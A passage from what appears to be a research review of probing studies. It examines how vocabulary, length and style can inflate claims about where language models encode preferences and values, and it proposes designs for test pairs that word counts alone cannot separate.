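| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2% | 6.3% |

Three of the models scored 58% to 60% on natural comparisons and 6.3% to 26.7% on hard triplets. Scores so far below 50% mean that similarity consistently followed the wording. Blair and colleagues explain this by splitting the difference between the two similarities into two parts. With $a$ for the person's own text, $p$ for the statement they prefer and $n$ for the other one,

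$$\cos(a,p) - \cos(a,n) = \Delta_S + \Delta_T$$

where $\Delta_S$ comes from the dimensions that reflect opinion and $\Delta_T$ from everything else, including wording and style. In ordinary text, both parts tend to be positive, because people who agree often use similar words. Hard triplets are built to make $\Delta_T$ negative. In the example about religion, sentence-T5-XL gave similarities of 0.82 and 0.87, so the difference was −0.05 and the model ranked the reversed opinion closer.

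Fine-tuning sentence-T5-XL on 750 artificial hard triplets raised its score from 48.3% to 80.0% on the hard test and from 65.2% to 68.6% on natural comparisons. When the researchers instead fine-tuned it on triplets in which wording and opinion agreed, it scored 67.0% on natural comparisons, only 1.6 points lower, but 59.3% on the hard test, about 21 points lower. A test set in which wording matches opinion can therefore barely distinguish a model that tracks opinion from one that relies much more on wording. Testing a probe on lexically separable pairs has the same problem.

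An embedding can contain information about opinions even when its similarity score is low. The researchers left sentence-T5-XL unchanged and used people's votes on each topic to learn a linear map from its embeddings to 20 dimensions. Distances after this mapping ranked 77.6% of natural comparisons and 81.1% of hard triplets correctly, although the map was never trained on hard triplets. Cosine similarity weights every dimension equally, while a trained map can pick out the dimensions that matter for the topic.

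This success may still depend on individual words. The hard triplets make overall word overlap misleading, but they don't hold the words fixed, so "legal" and "illegal" remain strong clues to opposite opinions. A map trained on votes about abortion could learn a direction that separates these two words and similar ones. Same-multiset pairs would rule this out.

### How far the apparent location moves

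Only the BERT studies compare examples where the words help the probe and examples where they don't. The other two layer studies show which layers work best for a probe when word identity can't give the answer.

| Study | When words help | When words don't help | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papadimitriou and colleagues | Accurate from layer 0 | Accurate after the middle layers | 12 |
| Scivetti and Schneider | Above 90% by layer 5 | Most accurate at layer 9 | 12 |
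| Zacharopoulos and colleagues | No comparison | Most accurate in the middle layers | 32 |
| Zhang and colleagues | No comparison | Most accurate in the middle layers | 36 |

These results support the claim that vocabulary can make a distinction seem to be encoded earlier than it is. The size of the shift depends on how the profile is summarised. For grammatical role in BERT, the layer at which a probe becomes reliable moves by about half the depth of the network. For the phrases with "to", the shift appears smaller, at a few layers, and for some word orders there is hardly any. The compositional moral pairs also had their best layer around the middle, but in those pairs the label changed along with the words.

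The first layer with above-chance accuracy moves much less. In the Greek experiment, the probe beat chance from the early layers onwards, as expected, since a single layer of attention can make word order detectable. The first above-chance layer can therefore be misleadingly early even when the vocabulary is perfectly matched.

The shift should go in the same direction for values and preferences, because a probe can use the words at the input whether the label is "subject" or "honest". The hard triplets confirm that wording and opinion are closely tied in ordinary text.

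The size of the shift is much less likely to carry over. The subject of a clause usually depends on a few nearby words, while a preference between two answers may depend on the prompt, on facts about the world and on several sentences at once. A linear probe might therefore find the preference at a later layer than grammatical role, or not at all. A probe's success at an early layer is also harder to dismiss as a mistake when the concept is a value. Wrongdoing is part of the meaning of "betrayed" in a way that being a grammatical object is not part of the meaning of "onion", so a model whose embedding of "betrayed" reflects wrongdoing has encoded something about morality at the input.

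Pairs with identical words introduce a syntactic confound, such as the negation in the truth pair. If these pairs produced a peak in the middle layers, the peak might mark where the model works out negation, and the model could need little further processing to get from there to honesty. Pairs with neutral content, such as "the bus, not the train" and "the train, not the bus", would help test this. If a probe for which option the speaker chose peaked at the same layers, the profile for the truth pair would be weak evidence about where the model encodes honesty.

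## Where probes place preferences in trained models, and whether the model uses what they read

Studies of human preference usually probe natural answers, which differ in length, style and content as well as in quality. Three studies from 2026 found that such probes tend to work best around the middle of the model or later. If the probes relied only on vocabulary, they should work about as well in the first layers, so these findings seem less likely to reflect vocabulary alone than the flat profile for the moral pairs.

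Sinha and colleagues compared six kinds of preference training. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, used probes to label new preference data cheaply. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, trained a separate probe on each attention head. (The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that work in parallel.)

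| Study | Models | Data | Readout | Where probes did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | SmolLM3-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B | UltraFeedback | Final token, chosen minus rejected | Layers 19 of 36, 11 of 28 and 24 of 36 |
| Galatolo and Beloucif | Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 | HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, Nectar | Final token, average or maximum over the completion | Middle to late layers, about 15 of 28 in Qwen 3 0.6B |
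| Ma and colleagues | Six Llama, Qwen and Yi models | HH-RLHF, TruthfulQA, HelpSteer2 | One head's output at the final token | Mostly middle layers for harmlessness, honesty and helpfulness |

None of the three probing analyses includes a text-only classifier, so their lexical floors are unknown.

### Low scores on noisy preferences

Galatolo and Beloucif trained their probes on 500 labelled pairs. The table gives accuracy on unseen pairs for models that had no preference training.

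| Model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.2% | 62.6% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.5% | 60.2% | 79.0% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 57.7% | 62.1% | 75.3% |

The researchers note that annotators of HH-RLHF agree with each other only about 63% of the time, and they treat this as roughly the highest score a probe could reach. The real limit is probably higher. Suppose that two annotators each match some underlying preference with probability $q$, independently of each other. They agree when both match it or both miss it:

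$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.63$$

This gives $q \approx 0.755$. A probe that recovered the underlying preference perfectly would therefore match one annotator's labels about 75% of the time, and the probes score well below that.

The HH-RLHF scores are so low that vocabulary can't have inflated them by much. But even a weak cue could put a probe 8 to 12 points above chance, and length is an obvious candidate. Galatolo and Beloucif found that most of the probe's mistakes on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback involved two completions of similar length. They suggest that people's preferences are most subjective on these pairs, but a probe that relied on length would make the same mistakes. On Nectar, the mistakes tended to involve completions of different lengths, and they suggest training on length-matched pairs to avoid length bias.

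They ruled out some other explanations. The separation disappeared when they shuffled the labels. It also appeared in Llama 2, which came out four months before Nectar and so can't have memorised its labels. Neither check tests whether differences in wording or length explain the separation.

They also report that the averages of the chosen and rejected activations lie 2.63 to 3.75 standard deviations apart. If the two groups followed bell curves with that separation, a classifier could reach 91% to 97% accuracy, far above what the probes achieved. But in a space with a thousand or more dimensions, small chance differences in each dimension can add up to a large distance, so the probes' accuracy is a better measure of how separable the groups are.

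### High scores on UltraFeedback

Sinha and colleagues report much higher accuracy. The table gives the score at the best layer, with the layer number in brackets. The first row is for the public instruction-tuned models, and the other rows are for the same models after further preference training.

| Further training | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% (19) | 84.4% (11) | 89.0% (24) |
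| PPO | 76.6% (18) | 84.7% (11) | 89.0% (22) |
| SimPO | 76.6% (18) | 84.6% (11) | 89.1% (24) |
| DPO | 76.7% (18) | 80.3% (13) | 84.7% (20) |
| ORPO | 76.9% (18) | 78.6% (25) | 85.4% (22) |
| GRPO | 81.8% (19) | 94.6% (13) | 94.8% (20) |
| KTO | 92.2% (22) | 95.8% (24) | 97.0% (25) |

These scores are hard to reconcile with other results on UltraFeedback. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, fine-tuned whole models with a linear output to rank UltraFeedback pairs, and the models averaged 75.2% on unseen pairs. It would be surprising if a linear probe reached 89% on a model never trained for this task. Sinha and colleagues had 10,000 pairs to train and test on, far more than the 500 Galatolo and Beloucif used for training, and the versions of the dataset may differ. These differences could explain part of the gap.

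Another possible cause is that each pair enters the data twice, as $+\Delta x$ and $-\Delta x$. For a linear probe without a constant term, the two copies are equivalent, because a weight vector that gets one right also gets the other right. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four-fifths of the examples and tests on the rest, but their description of the probes doesn't mention keeping both copies in the same fold. If they assigned examples to folds at random, about 80% of the test examples would have their mirror image in the training set.

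A linear probe can partly memorise such data. Llama-3.2-3B's activations have 3,072 dimensions, and by a rough least-squares estimate, a probe fitted to 10,000 pairs would get about three-quarters of its training pairs right even if the labels were random. The mirrored copies could then raise a useless probe's accuracy to about 70%. The estimate assumes that activations use all dimensions equally, but real activations use some more than others, and how unevenly they do so varies by layer. The duplication could therefore also change the shape of the layer profile.

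The comparison between training methods is also uncertain because the probes may not have used the same data. The paper says that the pairs for each probe came from the "corresponding" version of UltraFeedback. If that means the version used to train each model, KTO's probe had different data from most of the others. KTO trains on separate completions marked good or bad, so its chosen and rejected texts may not share a prompt. The KTO probe's high scores could therefore reflect texts that are easier to tell apart.

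The best layer is also unstable. In Llama-3.2-3B, it moved from layer 11 to layer 24 after KTO and to layer 25 after ORPO, although accuracy rose in one case and fell in the other. Sinha and colleagues describe the profiles as two-humped, so a change in the humps' relative heights can move the peak by a dozen layers. Rizwan and colleagues' curve for token identity has a somewhat similar shape, but the studies used different texts and readouts, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that these probes rely on words.

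### Attention heads for different values

Ma and colleagues looked for attention heads that encode six properties of an answer. They took data on harmlessness from HH-RLHF and on honesty from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Data on helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity came from HelpSteer2, whose answers are rated from 0 to 4 on each property. They kept only answers with high or low ratings, then trained a linear probe on each head's output at the final token.

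In Qwen3-8B, fewer than 3% of heads scored above 0.8 for harmlessness, honesty, helpfulness or coherence. Many more carried usable information about verbosity and complexity. Ma and colleagues attribute this to both being surface properties of a text.

The choice of labels can change which heads the probes select, even for the same model and concept. For coherence, the researchers first counted ratings of 0 and 1 as incoherent, then repeated the analysis counting only 0. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.24. Suppressing the top heads from the first ranking lowered the model's coherence score from 0.79 to 0.22, while suppressing those from the second left it at 0.85.

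### Which location claims vocabulary threatens

Claims about where a preference first appears are the most vulnerable to confounding by wording and length. In Qwen 3 0.6B, probe accuracy on Nectar rises steeply in the early layers. Those layers may be computing which answer is better, or attention may be moving information about words and length to the positions the probe reads.

The later peak is harder to explain by vocabulary alone, because accuracy in the same model keeps rising until about layer 15, well after attention could have collected the words. The label may be easier to extract by then because the model has formed a representation of preference, but it may also be because the model has combined the words into phrases or formed a clearer record of style.

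For HH-RLHF, probe accuracy is low and peaks in the middle-to-late layers, so the probes are unlikely to have falsely located preferences in an early layer. Their low accuracy also means they provide little evidence that any layer represents preferences.

Vocabulary is a more serious problem for the claim that models encode preferences before any preference training. Galatolo and Beloucif base this claim on probes that score about the same on pretrained and preference-trained models, with differences mostly below three points. Any pretrained model represents words and length, so a probe that used only those would also score about the same on both.

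Comparing two models on the same pairs is safer, because the wording of the pairs can't explain a difference between the models. Galatolo and Beloucif made this comparison with PRISM, a preference dataset with annotators from many countries. They found that the chosen and rejected completions had distinct average activations in a pretrained Llama 3.2 1B, but that the difference was much smaller in the public version that had been through preference training. They conclude that standard training erases preferences that differ from the mainstream. Training may instead have reduced the model's sensitivity to stylistic differences that happened to go with those preferences.

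### Decoding a preference and acting on it

Even a probe that detects more than words may read something the model doesn't use to choose its answers. Sinha and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B's score on MT-Bench, a test in which another model grades answers to questions in several subjects, fell from 6.33 to 2.12 after ORPO training. The preference probe's accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 78.6%. KTO training raised the probe's accuracy to 95.8% but left the MT-Bench score almost unchanged at 6.31. Even if all the probe scores are somewhat inflated, they are a poor measure of the quality of the model's answers.

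A small model can also fail to judge pairs that a probe separates. When Galatolo and Beloucif asked an instruction-tuned Qwen 3 0.6B which of two Nectar completions was better, it was right 49.8% of the time, no better than chance. A probe on the model's activations scored 75.3%. They conclude that the model contains a preference signal that it can't express. But the same result would occur if the probe detected length or wording and the model didn't use them to choose between completions. A word-count classifier trained on the same 500 pairs would help decide between these explanations.

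Ma and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a model uses what probes find. They suppressed the top 15% of attention heads for each property by multiplying their output by about 0.001, and another language model then judged whether each of the resulting answers had the property. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the scores for randomly chosen heads averaged over five selections.

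| Property | No change | Random heads suppressed | Selected heads suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Honesty | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Helpfulness | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Coherence | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Complexity | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Verbosity | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The selected heads mattered significantly more than random ones in all six models for honesty, helpfulness and coherence, and in four of the six for harmlessness. The verbosity and complexity heads made little difference, even though probes could decode those properties from many places.

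The experiment doesn't show that the selected heads represent values. A head that collects important words from an answer could score well on a probe, and removing it could make the model worse at writing. Suppressing the heads selected for harmlessness, honesty or helpfulness also affected the other two, because the three sets shared many heads. A judge might mark a garbled answer as unhelpful, dishonest and incoherent.

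To check for general damage, Ma and colleagues measured how well the altered models predicted ordinary text. In each of the four models tested, the error measure was identical to two decimal places whether they suppressed no heads, the selected heads or random heads. They take this as evidence that the selected heads are specific to values. But suppressing random heads had lowered honesty in Llama-3.1-8B from 0.61 to about 0.40, so it is hard to believe that it had no effect on predicting text. The suppression may not have been active during this test.

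They also strengthened the selected heads, instead of suppressing them, by adding the average difference between positive and negative examples. The effects were mostly small. One of the largest was a rise in honesty from 0.62 to 0.69 in Yi-1.5-9B, which may partly reflect the wording of those examples.

### When training teaches the model the words

A probe trained on lexically separable pairs can mislead in two ways. It may detect words while the model represents something richer. Or the model may have learned from such pairs to favour certain words, in which case the probe describes the model correctly, but the model has not learned the intended preference.

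Razin and colleagues studied the second possibility in reward models, which score answers. An explicit reward model applies a linear function to the final activation, much as a probe does, but developers usually train the rest of the model along with it. An implicit reward model has no separate output. Its score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ depends on how much more likely training has made that answer:

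$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities, $\pi_0$ gives its probabilities before training, and $\beta$ is a constant. DPO trains a language model on this reward, so a DPO-trained model is also an implicit reward model.

A simple case shows why this reward may depend on particular tokens. Suppose that every training answer is a single token, and training changes only the final matrix that turns activations into token probabilities. Each token $v$ has its own row $u_v$ in that matrix, and $h_x$ is the activation at the end of the prompt. The difference in reward between tokens $v$ and $w$ is

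$$r(x,v) - r(x,w) = \beta\big[(u_v - u_w) - (u_v^0 - u_w^0)\big]\cdot h_x$$

where the superscript 0 marks the rows before training. A training pair therefore changes only the rows of its own two tokens. If neither $v$ nor $w$ occurred in a training pair, their rows stay the same and the difference remains zero. The implicit reward model ties on every pair of new tokens, which counts as 50% accuracy, however well $h_x$ represents the prompt. An explicit reward model can still rank new tokens correctly if their activations resemble those of the training answers in the right way.

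With longer answers, training can even push a paraphrase in the wrong direction. Razin and colleagues show that raising the reward of a chosen answer changes the reward of another answer by a sum of terms, one for each pair of positions. When the contexts have similar activations, the sign of a term depends on whether the next tokens match. Suppose that "agree" and "concur" each have a probability of 0.4 in both contexts, and no other token is likely. The coefficient is

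$$1 - 0.4 - 0.4 + (0.4^2 + 0.4^2) = 0.52$$

if both answers use "agree", and

$$0 - 0.4 - 0.4 + (0.4^2 + 0.4^2) = -0.48$$

if one uses "agree" and the other "concur". Rewarding the first word can thus lower the reward of its synonym, because the two compete for the same position.

The researchers tested this with questions about whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four answers that agreed and four that disagreed, trained both kinds of reward model to prefer agreement, and then tested them on paraphrases of the answers. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. On the paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit models were right about 2% of the time. A score that far below 50% means the implicit models had learned to prefer the wording of the training answers and, as a side effect, ranked disagreement above agreement when the wording changed.

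In a separate check, Razin and colleagues used the activations of the language models to compute a linear boundary between the original answers. For instruction-tuned models, it ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. This is almost the reverse of a misleading probe, because a linear readout generalised to new wording while the model's trained probabilities did not. (Similar word embeddings for different expressions of agreement might be enough for such a readout to succeed.)

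The results on realistic data are less uniform. The researchers trained six models on UltraFeedback and, separately, on RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset. They tested the models on unseen pairs, pairs with similar content in different wording, and pairs from other subjects.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Different wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
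| UltraFeedback | Other subjects | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Other subjects | 50.5% | 51.7% |

On RewardMATH, the implicit models' accuracy falls from 97.2% to near chance while the explicit models remain accurate, which is strong evidence that implicit models rely on wording. On UltraFeedback, changing the wording lowers accuracy by 8.7 points for the explicit models and 4.4 for the implicit ones. These losses are similar shares of their advantage over chance (about 35% and 30%). The implicit models are still less accurate, but the UltraFeedback results don't show that new wording harms them more. The implicit models also did better on other subjects.

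Implicit models can learn more than words when the training pairs require it. In another experiment, each prompt described a network of points, and each answer listed the points in some order. The chosen answer formed a route that visits every point once and returns to the start, and the rejected answer didn't. Both contained the same points, so counting them couldn't reveal the label. The implicit models reached 99.3% on unseen pairs, slightly above the explicit models' 98.0%. How much implicit models rely on wording therefore depends on the training pairs as well as on how the models compute the reward.

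Layer profiles may not reveal what a model has learned in this way. In the single-token case, training changes only the output matrix, so every earlier activation stays the same. Probes would give identical profiles before and after training, even though the model now favours certain tokens. Ordinary training changes the earlier layers too, and Razin and colleagues allowed this in their experiments. Even so, researchers should also test the model's own ranking on paraphrased answers. If only the probe fails on them, the problem is in the probe. If the model's ranking also reverses, the model has probably learned to favour particular words.

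Using probes to label training data could pass such a cue from one model to another. Galatolo and Beloucif used their probes to label up to 50,000 HH-RLHF pairs, then trained models on those labels. In four of five cases, the models trained with DPO won more often than they lost against models trained on random labels, as judged by a language model, so the labels contain something useful. If they partly reflect a preference for longer answers, the new model will learn that preference too.

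### Concepts that are partly vocabulary

Some concepts really are encoded early, as the example of "betrayed" suggested, since wrongdoing is part of the word's meaning. The case is stronger for toxicity, because a slur is offensive in most sentences that contain it. A probe that detects toxicity at the input from the embeddings of slurs and insults has found a real part of how the model represents toxicity. Removing all such words from the test pairs would leave a narrower concept, such as hostility without hostile vocabulary. A later peak for that concept wouldn't show that the earlier result was wrong.

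Sinha and colleagues mention earlier research in which DPO made toxicity harder to decode from early layers and shifted it to later ones. That finding is meaningful only if early layers carried information about toxicity before DPO. But vocabulary doesn't always show whether text is toxic. A probe that only detects words will wrongly flag an insult quoted in order to report it, and will miss a threat made entirely of polite words.

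Verbosity is an even clearer case, since it is largely a matter of length, so finding information about it in many heads doesn't suggest that the probe is flawed. Harmlessness is a more mixed case. The judge that Ma and colleagues used counted an answer as safe if it avoided responding to a harmful request, for example by saying "I can't help with that". Under this definition, a few stock phrases identify most safe answers, and an early layer could represent them well. But the layer would be representing refusal, and refusing a request for first aid doesn't prevent harm.

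The argument is weakest for preference itself. People may prefer a refusal when the request is for a weapon but reject the same refusal when it is for a recipe. Some words, such as polite ones, make an answer more likely to please, but whether an answer is better usually depends on the question. A probe that finds "preference" in the first layer from the completion's words alone has most likely found the style annotators tended to choose.

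## How to build pairs that words alone cannot separate

To stop word counts from predicting the label, a researcher has to control which words appear on each side of the pairs. Four designs do this with increasing strictness, but each still leaves cues that a probe could use.

| Design | What it removes | What a probe can still use | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched single-word swaps | Differences in topic, length and structure | The swapped word | Very little |
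| Word lists held out between training and test | Memorised words | Similarity between words | Discarded pairs |
| Crossed prompts | Every cue in the completion alone | Combinations of prompt and completion | Two believable prompts for each pair |
| Same-multiset pairs | All word counts, and length | Word order, adjacent words, fluency | Few concepts fit |

### Swaps and held-out words

The betrayal pair is a single-word swap. Swaps are easy to write and usually sound natural, and a probe can't tell the two sides apart by topic or sentence length. But the sides differ only in the swapped word, so if the same words recur across pairs, they are the easiest cue for a probe to learn.

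Holding out words removes the benefit of seeing the same word in training and test pairs. The researcher divides the contrasting words into a training list and a test list, so a weight learned for "betrayed" is useless on the test pairs. This can waste a lot of data when words recur with different partners, because a pair is usable only if both of its words are on the same list. With 200 such pairs and 80% of the words on the training list, about 128 pairs remain for training and 8 for testing, and the researcher has to discard the other 64. If each word always has the same partner, the researcher can put both on the same list and lose nothing.

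Words with similar embeddings still get similar weights, so researchers also need the static-embedding baseline.

### Crossed prompts

In a crossed design, a classifier that receives only the completions gets half the pairs right, whether it uses vocabulary, word order, length or fluency.

Researchers can balance single words in a similar way. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), a study of Google's Gemma 4, used pairs of project-management terms such as "Scrum" and "Kanban". Either word was meant to be a plausible answer to the same question in all four counterbalanced configurations. The researchers chose 15 candidate pairs by hand, and automatic filters removed two.

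If the model answers by choosing a label such as (A) or (B), the label is one more word to balance. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) repeated all its experiments with seven sets of labels, including letters, numerals, number words and a pair of symbols, changing nothing else. An effect that appears with all seven sets is unlikely to depend on a particular label, although it could still depend on words in the options.

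Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, built a crossed dataset called Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR). Each item has one prompt, two completions and two contexts, and changing the context reverses which completion is preferred. In one version, the context is a sentence about what matters in the answer, and in the other it describes the user's situation. The dataset has 10,167 training items and 1,000 test items, and no prompt appears in both sets. The researchers used it to train and test reward models and did not probe activations.

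GPT-4 Turbo generated the data. In a small blind check, human judgements matched the labels for 97% of samples with criteria and 95% of those with situations.

The table compares RPR's criteria version with Preference Bench, another dataset that supplies a context for each comparison. It shows the model's agreement with the labels with and without that context.

| Model | RPR, no context | RPR, with context | Preference Bench, no context | Preference Bench, with context |
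|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM 13B | 52.3% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 91.0% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 51.6% | 92.5% | 91.6% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 85.4% | 86.0% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned partly on RPR | 51.1% | 98.5% | 91.3% | 91.9% |

On Preference Bench, the preferred completion can nearly always be identified without the context. A dataset can therefore include contexts without being crossed, and hiding the context is a quick way to check. Pitis and colleagues also added an instruction to Preference Bench to give deliberately bad answers, which should have reversed the preferences. Llama 3 Instruct 8B's choices still matched the original labels 86.5% of the time.

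RPR would be a reasonable starting point for a layer profile of preference, but it also has a lexical cue. One prompt asks for an essay about pineapple on pizza. The first criterion calls for nutritional facts and historical data, and the matching completion contains "nutritional" and "historical". The second is about economic impact, and its completion contains "economic" and "impact". A classifier could therefore find the preferred completion by picking the one that shares more words with the criterion. A linear classifier on word counts can't compute this overlap, but attention compares tokens with earlier ones and might detect the repetition within a few layers. Researchers who probe with RPR should report how well the overlap rule does and reword the criteria if it does well.

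### Same-multiset completions

No testbed from 2025 or 2026 seems to offer preference pairs about a human value in which both completions use the same tokens. The closest is the route experiment by Razin and colleagues, where both answers listed the same points in different orders, but the chosen answer was a correct route, not an answer that people preferred. Anyone who wants such pairs for honesty or helpfulness will probably have to write them.

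The "X, not Y" form of the truth pair also works for motives:

- "He lied to protect his brother, not himself"
- "He lied to protect himself, not his brother"

For helpfulness, a researcher can build a pair by exchanging two details in an answer. If the prompt asks how to hard-boil eggs, "Boil them for ten minutes, then cool them for two" is better than the version with "ten" and "two" reversed. Both versions contain the same words, unlike a moral pair that contrasts "protect" with "humiliate". The same exchange works inside a long answer, which would make the pairs more like real preference data.

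Combining same-multiset completions with crossed prompts is stricter than using either design alone. Crossing the prompts prevents a classifier from telling whether a completion is preferred without seeing the prompt. Because the two completions have the same word counts, even a nonlinear classifier given the word counts of both the prompt and the completion can't do better than chance.

Researchers also have to decide whether to train on these pairs or only test on them. Scivetti and Schneider trained their probe on phrases in the normal order and tested it on rearranged ones, which shows what an ordinary probe relies on. To find the first layer where the distinction is available, researchers should train on same-multiset pairs too, because otherwise the probe may fail to use a weak signal from word order.

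### Auditing the truth pair

A language model receives token IDs, not words, so the audit should begin by sorting the IDs on each side and checking that the two lists match. Many tokenizers treat a capitalised word as a different token, and a word with a space before it as different from the same word without one. The truth pair passes because both halves begin with "I will tell her", which puts the contrasting phrases in mid-sentence. Shorter versions would fail:

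- "The truth, not what she wants to hear"
- "What she wants to hear, not the truth"

Suppose the two texts in a pair contain the same words, except that the first has "The" and "what" and the second has "What" and "the". Common word-counting software converts text to lower case and ignores punctuation, so the two texts would have identical counts and a classifier using them would score 50%. A probe on averaged input embeddings could still score 100% from the capital letters. A text classifier that counts the model's tokens avoids this mismatch.

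Position is the next problem. The two halves of the truth pair end in different words. A final full stop hides this only at layer 0, because one layer of attention can copy the preceding word to the full stop. Adding a second sentence frame balances the endings:

| After "I will tell her" | Side | Last word | Word after "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the truth, not what she wants to hear | Chosen | hear | what |
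| what she wants to hear, not the truth | Rejected | truth | the |
| not what she wants to hear but the truth | Chosen | truth | what |
| not the truth but what she wants to hear | Rejected | hear | the |

Each last word now appears once in a chosen sentence and once in a rejected one. "Truth" also comes early in one chosen sentence and late in the other, so its position alone no longer predicts the label.

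The word after "not" still separates the chosen sentences from the rejected ones. "Not the" occurs only on the rejected side, so a classifier on adjacent word pairs gets all four sentences right. Holding out one frame doesn't solve this, because a classifier trained on only the first two sentences would learn that "not what" is good and "not the" is bad, and would classify the other two perfectly.

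The test pairs therefore need new vocabulary as well as new frames. For example:

- "I will give my boss the real figures, not the ones he hopes for"
- "I will give my boss the ones he hopes for, not the real figures"

Here "not the" occurs on both sides. The only adjacent word pairs that differ are "figures" followed by a comma and "for" followed by a comma, and neither occurred in training. The word-pair classifier therefore gives both sides the same score, while a probe that had learned something about honesty could still succeed.

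Another solution is to add a verb that reverses the label. "I will hide from her the truth, not what she wants to hear" is dishonest, and swapping the two objects makes it honest. If "tell" and "hide from" are equally common, "not the" occurs equally often in honest and dishonest sentences. A linear classifier on adjacent word pairs then ranks exactly one of each matching "tell" pair and "hide from" pair correctly, or ties on both. A classifier on three-word sequences can still separate them, since "tell her the" is always honest and "from her the" is always dishonest. Crossed prompts would also balance "not the", but unlike the verb, they would change the label from honesty to whether the answer suits the prompt.

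### Length, fluency and plausibility

The two responses in a same-multiset pair always have equal length. In the other designs, the researcher should give both responses the same number of tokens. Otherwise a probe can use length to tell them apart, alone or in combination with the prompt.

The source of the text can be a separate cue. *Style over Substance* (2026) audited preference data in which people compared descriptions of emotions. Among the 1,625 pairs with a clear preference in one collection, a rule based only on which generator wrote each description matched 66.0% of the labels. The generators' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%, and the one with the longest average output won 63% of the time, so the source was not just a proxy for length. Every pair compared descriptions from two different generators, so the source could not be held fixed. Using one generator for both sides of each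 pair would avoid the problem.

Reordering words can also make one side sound wrong. *SugarCrepe* (2023), a benchmark for models that match images with captions, pairs each correct caption with a nearly identical incorrect one. In the paper's evaluation, people compared its incorrect captions with those in two earlier benchmarks, using 100 examples of each kind of change. For replaced words, they found the new captions more sensible in 29 cases and the old ones in 11, with 60 ties. For swapped words, the paper reports that 68% more of the new captions were sensible and 46% more were fluent. A model could do well on the older benchmarks just by rejecting strange captions.

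The truth pair has a mild form of this problem. People often announce that they will tell someone the truth, but seldom announce that they will say what she wants to hear. The model may therefore find the dishonest half more surprising, and a probe could detect the surprise. Third-person sentences in the past tense are more even:

- "He told her the truth, not what she wanted to hear"
- "He told her what she wanted to hear, not the truth"

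To measure the remaining difference between the two sides, a researcher can compute each side's average log-probability per token under a language model and report how often the chosen side has the higher value. If picking the side with the higher value is right for 80% of pairs, a probe accuracy of 80% is weak evidence that the probe detects honesty. People should also rate a sample for plausibility, since a grammatical sentence can still describe something implausible.

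### Automatic filters

Writing pairs by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly have language models write them and then filter the results. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) automated this for steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its output. Each pair is two lists of clues, one for each target word, such as "money, finance, teller, account" for "bank" and "money, finance, bonds, reserve" for "treasury". GPT-4o wrote 500 pairs of lists for each pair of target words, and four filters reduced them to about 130.

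One filter removed lists that contained the answer, a close synonym or a vague word such as "thing". It also removed pairs whose lists differed in length by more than two tokens. Another used GPT-4o to check each pair for problems such as leakage and imbalance. A third removed near-duplicates. All three filters are useful for test pairs too.

For the remaining filter, Wang and colleagues trained a probe on the model's final-layer activations and kept only pairs it could separate with an AUROC of at least 0.70. This makes sense for steering, where an inseparable contrast gives a poor vector. For a layer profile, the filter would be circular, because it would select examples on which a probe had already succeeded. It would also tend to keep pairs with strong lexical cues.

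A filter for layer profiles should remove pairs that a text-only classifier ranks correctly with high confidence. The researcher should train the classifier on other pairs and stop filtering when its accuracy on the remaining pairs is near 50%. Removing too many would leave pairs in which the words consistently predict the wrong member, which is also a lexical cue.

Agreement between language models doesn't guarantee that the labels mean what the researcher intended. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), language models wrote sentence pairs for 17 concepts, with one sentence meant to express the concept and the other to lack it. Henry kept a pair only if several models agreed on its label. Human raters then checked 180 pairs and found 119 (66%) clean. None of the ten moral valence pairs passed, because the sentences meant to be morally neutral were morally bad. The deception and causation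 pairs had a milder form of the same problem.

A probe can separate good from bad at least as easily as good from neutral, so high accuracy would not have revealed the error. Henry also found that the labels were reversed in about 72% of the pairs for exfiltration (secretly moving data out of a system), and corrected them.

### Keeping both sides of a pair together

Even carefully built pairs give misleading scores if one side is in the training set and the other in the test set. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) documents this error in the first version of the same study. The study used pairs from HH-RLHF and the model Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which runs its layers four times for each token.

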